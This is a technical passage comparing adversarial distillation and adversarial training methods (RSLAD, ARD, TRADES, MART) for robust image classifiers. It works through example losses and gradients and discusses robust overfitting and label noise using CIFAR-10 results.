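With equal training, RSLAD's lead over ARD at the best checkpoint falls from 2.3 points to 1.8. The lead grows to 2.6 points at the last checkpoint because RSLAD shows almost no robust overfitting. It loses 0.2 points between the two checkpoints, compared with 1.0 for ARD and 3.7 for standard adversarial training.

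RSLAD's lead over ARD doesn't hold in every set-up. Park and Min (2024), in *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, trained students with both methods for 200 epochs, using a different WideResNet-34-10 as teacher. The ResNet-18 students reached 48.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with RSLAD and 48.62% with ARD, although RSLAD was ahead with a MobileNetV2 student.

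### Does a KL attack help?

Goldblum and colleagues reported that maximising KL divergence in ARD's attack lowered clean accuracy without raising robust accuracy. In the ablation by Zi and colleagues, an attack that maximised KL divergence raised ARD's clean accuracy by 0.3 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.65. The two results are hard to compare because Goldblum and colleagues give no figures and don't specify which distributions their attack compared. They also usually trained MobileNetV2 rather than ResNet-18, and for 200 epochs rather than 300.

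Temperature may be the most important difference. RSLAD's attack uses τ = 1, while Goldblum and colleagues' formula for ARD applies the temperature, 30 on CIFAR-10, inside the attack as well. At τ = 30, the KL divergence is close to a squared distance between logits, which counts every class equally. If the teacher's logits for cat, dog and truck are (5, 4, −3), a perturbation that changes the student's logits to (5, 4, 0) produces a larger squared distance than one that changes them to (4, 5, −3), but only the second changes the predicted class.

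| Student's logits on x' | Predicted class | KL at τ = 1 | Approximate τ² · KL at τ = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 4, 0) | cat | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| (4, 5, −3) | dog | 0.46 | 0.33 |

At τ = 30, the attack selects the harmless perturbation. If Goldblum and colleagues ran their KL attack at this temperature, it would have produced poor adversarial examples. That would explain why the attack didn't help robustness, but it wouldn't so easily explain the lower clean accuracy.

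A later experiment supports using the KL attack to improve clean accuracy, but not to improve robustness. In *MMARD*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an attack that maximises KL(T(x') ‖ S(x')) in three existing methods. The target is the teacher's prediction on the adversarial image, so it changes as the attack changes x'. They report gains in clean and robust accuracy for all three methods. However, they trained the new versions for 300 epochs, while their baseline figures for ARD and IAD are identical to those that Zi and colleagues published for 200 epochs. The table adds the 300-epoch baselines. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

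| Outer loss | Original attack, baseline in MMARD | Original attack, 300 epochs | KL attack against T(x'), 300 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARD | 83.93% / 49.19% | 84.40% / 49.70% | 85.79% / 49.78% |
| IAD | 83.24% / 49.10% | 83.68% / 49.54% | 85.45% / 49.46% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% / 51.49% | 83.38% / 51.49% | 84.38% / 51.71% |

With equal training, the new attack raises clean accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points and changes accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.1 and +0.2 points. Goldblum and colleagues may therefore have been right that a KL attack does little for ARD's robustness, but these results show no loss in clean accuracy.

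Zi and colleagues found the opposite for an attack that uses T(x'). When the attack and the adversarial term both used T(x'), the student had 79.04% clean accuracy and 49.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. Restoring T(x) in the attack raised these to 82.95% and 51.26%, and restoring it in the adversarial term too added only 0.43 and 0.23 points. This is better evidence that the attack matters than the ablation against ARD, because the differences are much larger.

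Using T(x') in the attack could do harm because the attack seeks a large divergence between teacher and student, so it avoids perturbations that fool both in the same way. It also requires running the teacher at every PGD step, whereas RSLAD runs the teacher once per image.

Yet Wang and colleagues reached 84.06% clean accuracy and 52.05% under AutoAttack with T(x') as the target in both the attack and the adversarial term, and no clean term. Zi and colleagues used nearly the same loss, the same kind of student and a teacher with identical scores, but their clean accuracy was five points lower. The learning-rate schedules differ, but that seems unlikely to account for five points. The two setups may also differ in whether the attack's gradient passes through the teacher, which changes the direction of every PGD step. The effect of T(x') in the attack will remain unclear until someone runs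 both versions in the same code.

### When the teacher is wrong

Without hard labels, RSLAD has no way to correct the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher predicts the wrong class, the attack and both terms of the outer loss treat that class as correct, so the student learns to predict it robustly. In ARD, lowering α gives the true label some influence, but no value of α does this in RSLAD.

Park and Min measured the effect of correcting the teacher's errors in AdaAD, a successor of RSLAD that uses T(x') both in the attack and as the adversarial target. Their correction swaps the probabilities of the teacher's predicted class and the true class. If the teacher gives an image of a dog 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the corrected target has 0.3 for cat and 0.6 for dog. They also tried skipping the attack on images that the teacher misclassifies, so that the student sees only the clean versions.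 The results are for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaAD | 86.75% | 50.06% |
| Corrected targets on adversarial images | 87.27% | 50.13% |
| No attack on images the teacher misclassifies | 86.92% | 50.82% |
| No attack on these images, and corrected targets for them | 87.81% | 50.26% |

Correcting the targets raises clean accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but leaves robustness unchanged in one comparison and lowers it by 0.6 points in the other. Discarding labels therefore mostly reduces clean accuracy, at least when the teacher's own accuracy is as high as it is here (87.20%). This fits with what Lee and colleagues found, that hard labels on difficult images harm robustness. A teacher's mistakes fall mostly on difficult images, where a wrong but soft target may do less damage than forcing the student to predict the right class.

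The gain from skipping the attack need not conflict with the MART experiments, where robust accuracy dropped when misclassified images were left unperturbed. Those images had hard labels, which put more pressure on a model to use fragile features than a robust teacher's predictions do.

A loss can use labels without making them targets. IAD uses the label to set how much the student relies on the teacher for each image. It multiplies the teacher term by a power of the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on x', and gives the remaining weight to the student's own clean prediction. RSLAD has no way to make this adjustment.

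### Training on unlabelled images

The RSLAD loss needs only an image and a teacher, so it applies unchanged to unlabelled images. Zi and colleagues didn't test this, but results for related methods are encouraging. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images.

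These gains depend on the quality of whatever replaces the labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) studies boosting, which combines the outputs of a barely robust learner into a more robust classifier. Unlabelled data are enough for this if a pseudo-labeller classifies the clean images correctly. If it mislabels even a small share of them, the method instead needs a learner that tolerates wrong labels.

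RSLAD is at a disadvantage compared with robust self-training because its teacher is less accurate on clean images than the naturally trained network that supplies robust self-training's pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10, a naturally trained WideResNet-34-10 misclassifies 4.7% of clean test images, while the TRADES teacher of the same size misclassifies 15.1%. RSLAD can't use the more accurate network because Zi and colleagues found that soft labels from a naturally trained teacher greatly reduce the student's robustness.

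## What does each loss ask of the network on the same image?

Standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART, ARD and RSLAD differ in the targets they set for the attack, the clean image and the adversarial image. In the table, f is the network being trained (the student in ARD and RSLAD), and T is the fixed teacher.

| Training | Target of the attack | Target on the clean image | Target on the adversarial image | Per-example weight | Where the hard label enters | Teacher needed |
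| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial | y | none | y | none | attack, adversarial term | no |
| TRADES | f(x) | y | f(x) | none | clean term | no |
| MART | y | none | y and f(x) | 1 − p_y(x), on the KL term | attack, boosted cross-entropy, weight | no |
| ARD | y | none at α = 1, otherwise y | T(x) | none | attack, and clean term if α < 1 | yes |
| RSLAD | T(x) | T(x) | T(x) | none | nowhere | yes |

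In standard training, TRADES and RSLAD, the attack and the adversarial term use the same target, so the attack searches for the point where the adversarial term is largest. MART and ARD attack with the hard label but train wholly or partly on a soft target, so their x' need not be the point where the loss they minimise is largest. Zi and colleagues write that every method after standard training uses soft predictions in both the attack and the outer loss, but their own table of losses lists a hard-label attack for MART and ARD.

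### The losses on a correctly classified image

Take three classes, of which the first is correct, and these predictions:

- f(x) = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)
- f(x') = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1)
- T(x) = (0.7, 0.25, 0.05)

The network classifies the clean image correctly, and the attack makes it choose the second class. In practice each method's attack would find a different x', but using the same x' for all methods isolates the effect of the outer loss. The settings are β = 6 for TRADES and MART, τ = 1 throughout, α = 1 for ARD and α = 5/6 for RSLAD.

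The losses need three KL divergences:

KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = 0.208

KL(T(x) ‖ f(x')) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.3) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.6) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.1) = 0.340

KL(T(x) ‖ f(x)) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.6) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.3) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.1) = 0.028

MART's boosted cross-entropy is −log 0.3 − log(1 − 0.6) = 2.120, and its KL term has a weight of 6 × (1 − 0.6) = 2.4.

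| Training | Clean term | Adversarial term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial | none | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| TRADES | 0.511 | 6 × 0.208 = 1.248 | 1.759 |
| MART | none | 2.120 + 2.4 × 0.208 = 2.619 | 2.619 |
| ARD | none | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| RSLAD | 1/6 × 0.028 = 0.005 | 5/6 × 0.340 = 0.283 | 0.288 |

MART's total is nine times RSLAD's, but the totals don't show which network is better or which method trains harder. If ARD used cross-entropy to T(x) instead of KL divergence, its loss would rise by the teacher's entropy, from 0.340 to 1.086, without any change in training. The multipliers are also partly arbitrary. RSLAD's two weights add up to 1, while TRADES weights its clean term by 1 and its KL term by 6. In plain gradient descent, doubling a whole loss has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

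### Gradients on the adversarial logits

The gradient shows what the update does with an image. For a fixed target t and a prediction p = softmax(z), the cross-entropy is

CE(t, p) = −Σ_k t_k log p_k = −Σ_k t_k z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The second step uses log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j) and the fact that the target's probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to z_k gives −t_k from the first term and exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) = p_k from the second, so

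∂CE/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

The KL divergence has the same gradient. The update moves the logits in the opposite direction, so a negative entry means that the logit rises. For f(x') = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the three possible targets give:

- (−0.7, 0.6, 0.1) for the hard label
- (−0.3, 0.3, 0) for the network's own clean prediction
- (−0.4, 0.35, 0.05) for the teacher

MART's margin term is −log(1 − p_m), where m is the strongest wrong class. Its gradient is p_m on that class's logit and −p_m p_k / (1 − p_m) on every other logit k, which here gives (−0.45, 0.6, −0.15). Adding the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy gives (−1.15, 1.2, −0.05). A gradient descent step therefore raises the third logit slightly, although the third class is also wrong, because the margin term penalises only the strongest wrong class.

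The last column below gives the prediction for x' at which the gradient vanishes if f(x) stays fixed.

| Training | Gradient on the logits of x' | Zero at f(x') = |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial | (−0.70, 0.60, 0.10) | (1, 0, 0) |
| TRADES | 6 × (−0.30, 0.30, 0) = (−1.80, 1.80, 0) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| MART | (−1.15, 1.20, −0.05) + 2.4 × (−0.30, 0.30, 0) = (−1.87, 1.92, −0.05) | (0.76, 0.16, 0.07) |
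| ARD | (−0.40, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) |
| RSLAD | 5/6 × (−0.40, 0.35, 0.05) = (−0.33, 0.29, 0.04) | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) |

All five losses raise the first logit and lower the second in nearly the same proportion, and the gradients from the hard label and the teacher are almost exactly parallel. The losses differ mainly in the output at which the gradient becomes zero. Once f(x') reaches (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), the teacher's gradient is zero, but the hard label's is still (−0.3, 0.25, 0.05), so training on the hard label keeps raising the network's confidence.

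This may be why Goldblum and colleagues found a hard-label term on x' both redundant and harmful in ARD. On an image like this one, the term adds almost nothing to the direction of the update, but it changes the output at which the gradient vanishes. With equal weights on the two terms, that output is the average of the two targets, (0.85, 0.125, 0.025).

ARD's usual temperature of 30 changes the gradient's direction somewhat. The gradient of τ² · KL at temperature τ is τ times the difference between the two softened predictions. At τ = 30 the gradient is (−0.37, 0.22, 0.15), so the third logit gets three times its gradient at τ = 1.

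The attack uses the same gradient formula but moves the logits along the gradient instead of against it. At the clean image, the hard-label gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), so the attack pushes the second class's logit up three times as strongly as the third's. RSLAD's gradient is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), with equal values for the two wrong classes because the student's probability exceeds the teacher's by the same amount on both. The TRADES gradient is zero at the clean image, so its attack starts by adding random noise.

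### TRADES and MART as self-distillation

ARD's adversarial gradient is f(x') − T(x), and that of TRADES is β · (f(x') − f(x)). Apart from the multiplier, TRADES just replaces the teacher with the network itself. Zi and colleagues also read TRADES this way, as self-distillation. They read MART as self-distillation too, but with a focus on images whose correct class has a low probability. They believe distillation contributes significantly to the success of all these methods, and say that robustness improves steadily from no distillation to self-distillation to a separate teacher.

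The evidence for that progression is thin. Their experiments don't include MART, and ARD beat TRADES by only 0.2 points on ResNet-18 under AutoAttack when both trained for 300 epochs. The methods also differ in more than their source of soft labels. But the reading describes the adversarial term exactly if we treat the clean prediction as a fixed target.

In TRADES and MART, the target for the adversarial image is the network's own prediction on the clean image, which changes during training and carries almost no information early on. Suppose the network at that stage outputs f(x) = (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) on the clean image and f(x') = (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) on the adversarial one. The KL divergence is then about 0.002, so even with β = 6 the KL term adds only 0.013 to the TRADES loss, while the clean cross-entropy adds 1.05. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared gradient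 sizes and found that the clean cross-entropy dominates TRADES in the first epochs. The network therefore learns first from hard labels, and its own prediction becomes a useful target only later.

The gradient also flows through the target unless the code blocks it, and Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't block it. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021), a paper on efficient adversarial training, writes the gradient of the second TRADES term as a sum of two parts. One part holds the clean prediction fixed and changes the adversarial one, as in ordinary distillation. The other holds the adversarial prediction fixed and changes the clean one, which amounts to training the teacher to match the student.

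The second part has a simple form. Differentiating KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) with respect to the clean logit of class k gives

f_k(x) · [ log( f_k(x) / f_k(x') ) − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) ]

In the example this is (0.29, −0.27, −0.02), or (1.75, −1.62, −0.12) after multiplying by β = 6. The clean cross-entropy adds (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), which gives a total of (1.35, −1.32, −0.02). So if we look only at the clean logits, TRADES lowers the correct class and raises the wrong one. This happens for any β above about 1.4.

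The clean logits don't move alone, though. The same weights produce both predictions, and x and x' are nearly identical images, so an update that raises a logit on one will usually raise it on the other. If both sets of logits moved by exactly the same amounts, the relevant gradient would be the sum of the clean and adversarial ones:

| TRADES, β = 6 | Clean logits | Adversarial logits | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
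| Gradient flows through f(x) | (1.35, −1.32, −0.02) | (−1.80, 1.80, 0) | (−0.45, 0.48, −0.02) |
| Gradient through f(x) blocked | (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10) | (−1.80, 1.80, 0) | (−2.20, 2.10, 0.10) |

Both versions favour the correct class, but letting the gradient flow removes about four fifths of the shared push towards it. This example uses invented probabilities for one image, so it shows the mechanism but not the size of the effect on CIFAR-10.

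MART has no cross-entropy term on the clean image to oppose the gradient through the KL target. Its KL term contributes a gradient of (0.70, −0.65, −0.05) on the clean logits, which pushes the network away from the correct class. If the code differentiates the factor 1 − p_y(x), that factor contributes (−0.30, 0.22, 0.07) and cancels less than half of this push.

None of this proves that blocking the gradient would be better. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023) takes the opposite view of the missing half. The clean-logit gradient above equals

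Σ_j f_k(x) f_j(x) · [ (z_k(x) − z_j(x)) − (z_k(x') − z_j(x')) ]

This is the gradient of a weighted squared error between logit differences, and with a fixed teacher it updates nothing. The paper treats this as a limitation of KL divergence in distillation, changes the loss so that the squared-error part always trains the network, and reports record robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It also adds class-wide information to the loss, so the record doesn't show how much the squared-error part contributes.

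### The losses on a misclassified image

Suppose the network misclassifies the clean image, with f(x) = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and f(x') = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), while the teacher still predicts (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). The KL divergence between the network's two predictions falls to 0.045, and MART's weight on it rises to 6 × (1 − 0.2) = 4.8.

| Training | Total loss | Gradient on the logits of x' | Zero at f(x') = |
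| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial | 2.303 | (−0.90, 0.80, 0.10) | (1, 0, 0) |
| TRADES | 1.609 + 0.271 = 1.880 | (−0.60, 0.60, 0) | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) |
| MART | 3.912 + 0.217 = 4.129 | (−1.78, 2.08, −0.30) | (0.41, 0.49, 0.10) |
| ARD | 1.037 | (−0.60, 0.55, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) |
| RSLAD | 0.097 + 0.864 = 0.961 | (−0.50, 0.46, 0.04) | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) |

The network is now further from the right answer, so the size of the gradient on the correct logit grows from 0.7 to 0.9 with the hard label and from 0.4 to 0.6 with the teacher's label. With TRADES it shrinks from 1.8 to 0.6, because the gradient depends on how much the attack changes the prediction, not on whether the prediction is right. When f(x') reaches (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the KL term is zero, but the network still misclassifies the adversarial image.

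In TRADES, the correction must then come from the clean cross-entropy, whose gradient on the clean logits is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). The KL term's gradient through its target adds (0.78, −0.75, −0.03), leaving (−0.02, −0.05, 0.07). This almost cancels the correction to the clean logits, so the correct class gains mainly through the adversarial logits and the shared weights. Blocking the gradient through the target would restore the full correction. So would an attack that left the predicted probabilities unchanged, since both parts of the KL gradient would then be zero.

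*The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) addresses this problem, arguing that aligning the two predictions on misclassified images is unnecessary or even harmful. It proposes perturbing the image in the direction that lowers the loss and using the network's prediction on that perturbed image as the target. The target still comes from the network, but the perturbation uses the label to move it towards the correct class.

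In MART the hard label acts on x' directly. The boosted cross-entropy contributes (−1.3, 1.6, −0.3) to MART's gradient, and the KL term contributes (−0.48, 0.48, 0). *Advancing Example Exploitation* (2023) describes MART's weight as strengthening robustness learning on easily misclassified images. That is correct relative to an unweighted KL term. But in these two examples, the KL term's gradient on the correct logit falls from 0.72 to 0.48 even though the weight doubles from 2.4 to 4.8, because the network's two predictions agree more closely in the second. The KL term still keeps MART's stopping point in the wrong class.

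The same paper analyses self-adaptive training, which keeps the KL term of TRADES but replaces the hard label in the clean term with another target. It also gives the clean term less weight on easily misclassified images. On an image like this one, that weakens the only term in TRADES that uses the correct label.

ARD and RSLAD avoid this difficulty because the teacher's prediction doesn't depend on the student's. But the benefit depends on the teacher being right. If the teacher instead predicted (0.25, 0.7, 0.05), the gradient before weighting would be (−0.15, 0.1, 0.05), hardly stronger than the unweighted (−0.1, 0.1, 0) from the student's own prediction. It would also vanish while the student still misclassified the adversarial image.

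IAD mixes the teacher's soft labels with the student's own clean prediction. If each gets half the weight, then with the correct teacher and f(x) held fixed, the combined target is (0.45, 0.475, 0.075), which still slightly favours the wrong class. A low weight on a correct teacher can therefore leave the student's mistake uncorrected.

A loss can also keep the teacher and add the label as a separate term. Melis and colleagues combine ARD's adversarial term at τ = 1 with a hard-label cross-entropy on the worst logits that interval arithmetic allows anywhere in the ball. This cross-entropy is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, rather than the loss at a point found by PGD. They add it to make robustness provable, but it also keeps pushing the prediction for a misclassified image towards the true class when the teacher is wrong.

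## Does a soft target help because it is soft or because its source is robust?

A robust teacher's soft label may help because it is soft, since a target below full confidence removes the pressure to fit every training image ever more closely. It may instead help because it comes from a robust network, whose probabilities carry information that other soft labels lack.

A teacher might label an image (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). Label smoothing with the same confidence gives (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), which is about as soft but doesn't show that the second class is the more likely mistake. Label smoothing also gives every image the same confidence, while a teacher may give 0.95 to a clear photograph and 0.4 to an ambiguous one. The experiments suggest that softness helps most on the right images, and that a robust network's predictions are a good way to identify them.

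### Three sources of soft labels in one loss

Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD's loss, which uses the same target in all three slots, and changed only the source of that target. The table adds a rough hard-label baseline, their 300-epoch run of standard adversarial training, which has no clean term.

| Target | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Fall in points |
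| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label (standard training) | 83.96% | 44.73% | 40.99% | 3.74 |
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% | 3.96 |
| Naturally trained teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% | 0.79 |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% | 0.17 |

Label smoothing uses no teacher, yet at the best checkpoint its robust accuracy is 3.2 points above the hard-label baseline. Training with a robust teacher gains 6.8 points over the same baseline, so softness alone might account for almost half of that gain. At the last checkpoint, softness might account for only 2.9 of 10.3 points, because label smoothing loses as much robust accuracy late in training as hard labels do.

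The robust teacher beats the natural one by 8.6 points, but this comparison doesn't show whether the robustness or the softness of its labels makes the difference. Zi and colleagues plot the labels, and the natural teacher's probabilities are concentrated around the true class, so its labels are both non-robust and hardly soft. Two controls that Zi and colleagues don't report could help separate these properties. One would raise the natural teacher's temperature until its average confidence matches the robust teacher's, while leaving the student at τ = 1. The other would keep the robust teacher's confidence on each image but divide the remaining probability equally among the wrong classes.

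The robust teacher's student is 2.3 points less accurate on clean inputs than the student trained with label smoothing. The natural teacher's labels are nearly hard, yet its student loses only a little robustness late in training. This fits poorly with any simple account in which such labels cause overfitting, though that student had less robustness to lose.

The benefit doesn't depend on a teacher trained with TRADES. Zi and colleagues also tried a teacher trained on hard labels with standard adversarial training and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs. The student reached 83.87% clean accuracy and 51.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, which fell to 51.09% by the end of training.

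### ARD with naturally trained teachers

Goldblum and colleagues ran ARD with teachers that have no robustness. The student in every row of the table is a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Teacher | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation on clean images | ResNet-18, natural | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ARD | ResNet-18, natural | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| ARD | WideResNet, natural | 84.43% | 42.51% |
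| Standard adversarial | none | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| ARD | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 82.63% | 50.42% |

The first two rows use the same kind of teacher at the same temperature and differ only in the student's input. Changing that input from x to x' raises robust accuracy from zero to 44.61%. A robust source adds another 5.8 points, or 7.9 when comparing the two WideResNets.

With natural teachers, the students are 2.3 and 4.4 points less robust than the network trained on hard labels. These runs are evidence that a non-robust source hurts robustness, but they hardly test softness. ARD flattens its targets with a temperature of 30 and also divides the student's logits by 30. The KL divergence therefore reaches zero only when the student's logits equal the teacher's up to a constant, and at τ = 1 the student is then as confident as the natural teacher. Raising the temperature on both sides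 changes how the loss weights the classes but not the prediction that minimizes it.

Goldblum and colleagues had expected natural teachers to do badly because a classifier's softmax output estimates class probabilities for images like its training images, and adversarial images come from a different distribution. They suspected that a natural teacher would be poorly calibrated on adversarial images, while an adversarially trained one might give better estimates. This reasoning assumes that an adversarial image has its own class probabilities, which need not match its label.

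### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, running for longer rarely makes test accuracy much worse, even after the network fits its training set perfectly. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that robust test performance declines as adversarial training continues, whether the method is standard adversarial training, faster FGSM-based training or TRADES. The paper named this decline robust overfitting and linked its onset to the first drop in the learning rate.

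In the main experiments of Zi and colleagues, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack falls from 45.83% at the best checkpoint to 43.64% at the last with standard adversarial training, while its clean accuracy rises from 83.38% to 84.44%. RSLAD loses only 0.2 points under AutoAttack, despite training for 300 epochs instead of 100. Training length greatly affects such comparisons. TRADES goes from 49.23% to 49.27% when trained for 100 epochs, but falls by 1.9 points when trained for 300.

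The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Clean accuracy often peaks at a different checkpoint, so early stopping often gives up some clean accuracy.

### Are hard labels noisy under attack?

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trace robust overfitting to the labels. Standard adversarial training gives the attacked image x' the same label as the original image x, although the attack may have made the image more ambiguous. Suppose the true class probabilities at x' are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If labels for many such images were drawn from those probabilities, 10% would be for the second or third class. The copied labels are all for the first class, so Dong and colleagues count 10% of them as noise.

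Even if the network already predicts these probabilities on x', training on the hard label keeps raising its confidence. Features that generalise don't support that extra confidence, so the network can only reach it by fitting details of the individual training image.

For a one-step attack on the true class probabilities, their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of noisy labels:

label noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · σ_m / L − (ε²/4) · σ_M − sampling error

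The quantity q is the average true probability of the assigned classes on clean images, and L bounds how fast that probability changes with the image. The constants σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the probability's matrix of second derivatives anywhere in the ball. The bound suggests more noise for larger perturbations and for more ambiguous data. If every clean label is certain, then q = 1 and the bound does not guarantee any noise.

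The theorem also requires σ_m to be positive, so the probability must curve upwards in every direction. This condition fails where the probability has a smooth maximum, as one would expect at a very clear photograph.

A second result extends the argument to real networks by showing that an adversarially trained network approximates the true class probabilities. The bound on its error grows with the number of balls, of radius at least ε, needed to cover the training images. If each image needs its own ball, the first part of the bound exceeds 1.8 for ten classes, even though the distance being bounded is at most 1. Fewer balls are needed if they are larger, but larger balls raise the other part of the bound. For CIFAR-10, the theory is better read as motivation than as a guarantee.

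The experiments are more persuasive. Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, then trained on them with no further attacks. Training on these images caused prominent overfitting at ε = 16/255, but training on the unperturbed images did not. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, a size they chose to make the test error comparable. So the overfitting depends on the perturbation pointing towards other classes while the label stays the same. Neither a changing attack nor the size of the perturbation is needed to explain it.

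They also found that robust overfitting depends on the perturbation radius and on data quality, as the theorem predicts. To test the effect of data quality, they kept the images for which an ensemble of networks gave the correct class the highest probability. These are also the easiest images, so difficulty could explain the result equally well.

Whether a label is noisy in this sense depends on the features that networks use. A person still sees a cat in the perturbed photograph and would call its label correct. The label-noise account works only if the perturbation changes features that predict the class on natural images, even if people don't notice them.

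*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) tested part of this account by assigning random labels to some training images in small tasks. As the share of random labels grew, error under PGD rose sharply, while clean test error rose much more slowly. Fitting noisy labels can therefore damage robustness while leaving clean accuracy almost intact, as happens in robust overfitting.

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) gives a counterexample to the claim that robust overfitting requires label noise. Its linear classifiers learn from correctly labelled data, with perturbations that never move a point across the true boundary. Robust generalisation still gets worse when regularisation is reduced well past the point where robust training accuracy reaches 100%. Early stopping also helps in this setting, without any label noise to avoid fitting. Label noise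 may still cause much of the robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, but showing that a remedy reduces robust overfitting doesn't prove that it works by removing noise.

### Learned smoothing and self-distillation

In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) smoothed the targets by distillation and the weights by averaging them over the later part of training. According to AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, the loss adds two distillation terms to the usual adversarial loss, one from an adversarially trained teacher and one from a naturally trained teacher. Both teachers are pre-trained and have the same architecture as the student.

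Across five datasets, Chen and colleagues report gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy. The natural teacher may explain why clean accuracy improved more. We can't tell from the combined result how much of the gain came from soft targets, because the method also averages the weights, which helps on its own.

Dong and colleagues provide a more direct test. They kept the adversarially trained self-teacher and left out both the natural teacher and the weight averaging. Their target for x' is

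λ · f^T(x') + (1 − λ) · y

where f is the self-teacher, T its temperature and λ the weight on its prediction. One version uses the settings of Chen and colleagues, T = 2 and λ = 0.5. The other picks both values automatically, by minimising the cross-entropy of the mixed target on adversarial validation images. All robust accuracies below are for a ResNet-18 variant under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

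| Dataset | Target | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard label | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-teacher, fixed settings | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-teacher, tuned settings | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard label | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-teacher, fixed settings | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 |
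| CIFAR-100 | Self-teacher, tuned settings | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 |

The tuned settings for CIFAR-10 were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. They use a lower temperature than the fixed settings but give the hard label much less weight, so the target is often softer. If the self-teacher predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the fixed settings give a target of (0.74, 0.17, 0.10) and the tuned settings give (0.62, 0.26, 0.12). The softer target nearly eliminates the overfitting with the teacher's architecture and training unchanged.

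Soft targets can evidently help without a larger or stronger teacher. With self-distillation, the best checkpoint gains only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 while the last gains 7.4, so the method mostly preserves robustness that the network would otherwise lose. It still relies on an adversarially trained source, so it doesn't show that arbitrary softness would do the same. Label smoothing in RSLAD's loss did not have that effect.

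On the label-noise account, x' has different class probabilities from x, so the target should come from the teacher's prediction on x'. Dong and colleagues use that target, but Zi and colleagues scored 0.23 points higher under AutoAttack when RSLAD's adversarial term used the prediction on x instead. That difference is too small to be strong evidence, but it doesn't support taking the target from x'.

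Other methods, including TRADES, generate soft labels without a separately trained teacher. In the 300-epoch runs of Zi and colleagues, TRADES's best checkpoint scores 1.6 points higher than label smoothing under AutoAttack and 2.0 points lower than RSLAD with a robust teacher, though the losses also differ in other ways. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) builds on the view that hard labels are noisy because they don't reflect how an attack shifts the data. *Soften to Defend* (2024) refines the labels under the network's own guidance to reduce memorisation. It found that in standard training the size of the gradient kept growing during robust overfitting, as one would expect if the network had difficulty fitting labels that its general features don't support.

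### Making a robust teacher's labels harder

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* kept one robust teacher and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its output, which made the target less soft without changing the teacher. The paper measured adversarial variance, which is how much predictions on attacked test images differ between students trained on different samples of the data. This variance rose steadily with the share of the true label, and higher variance went with greater robust overfitting.

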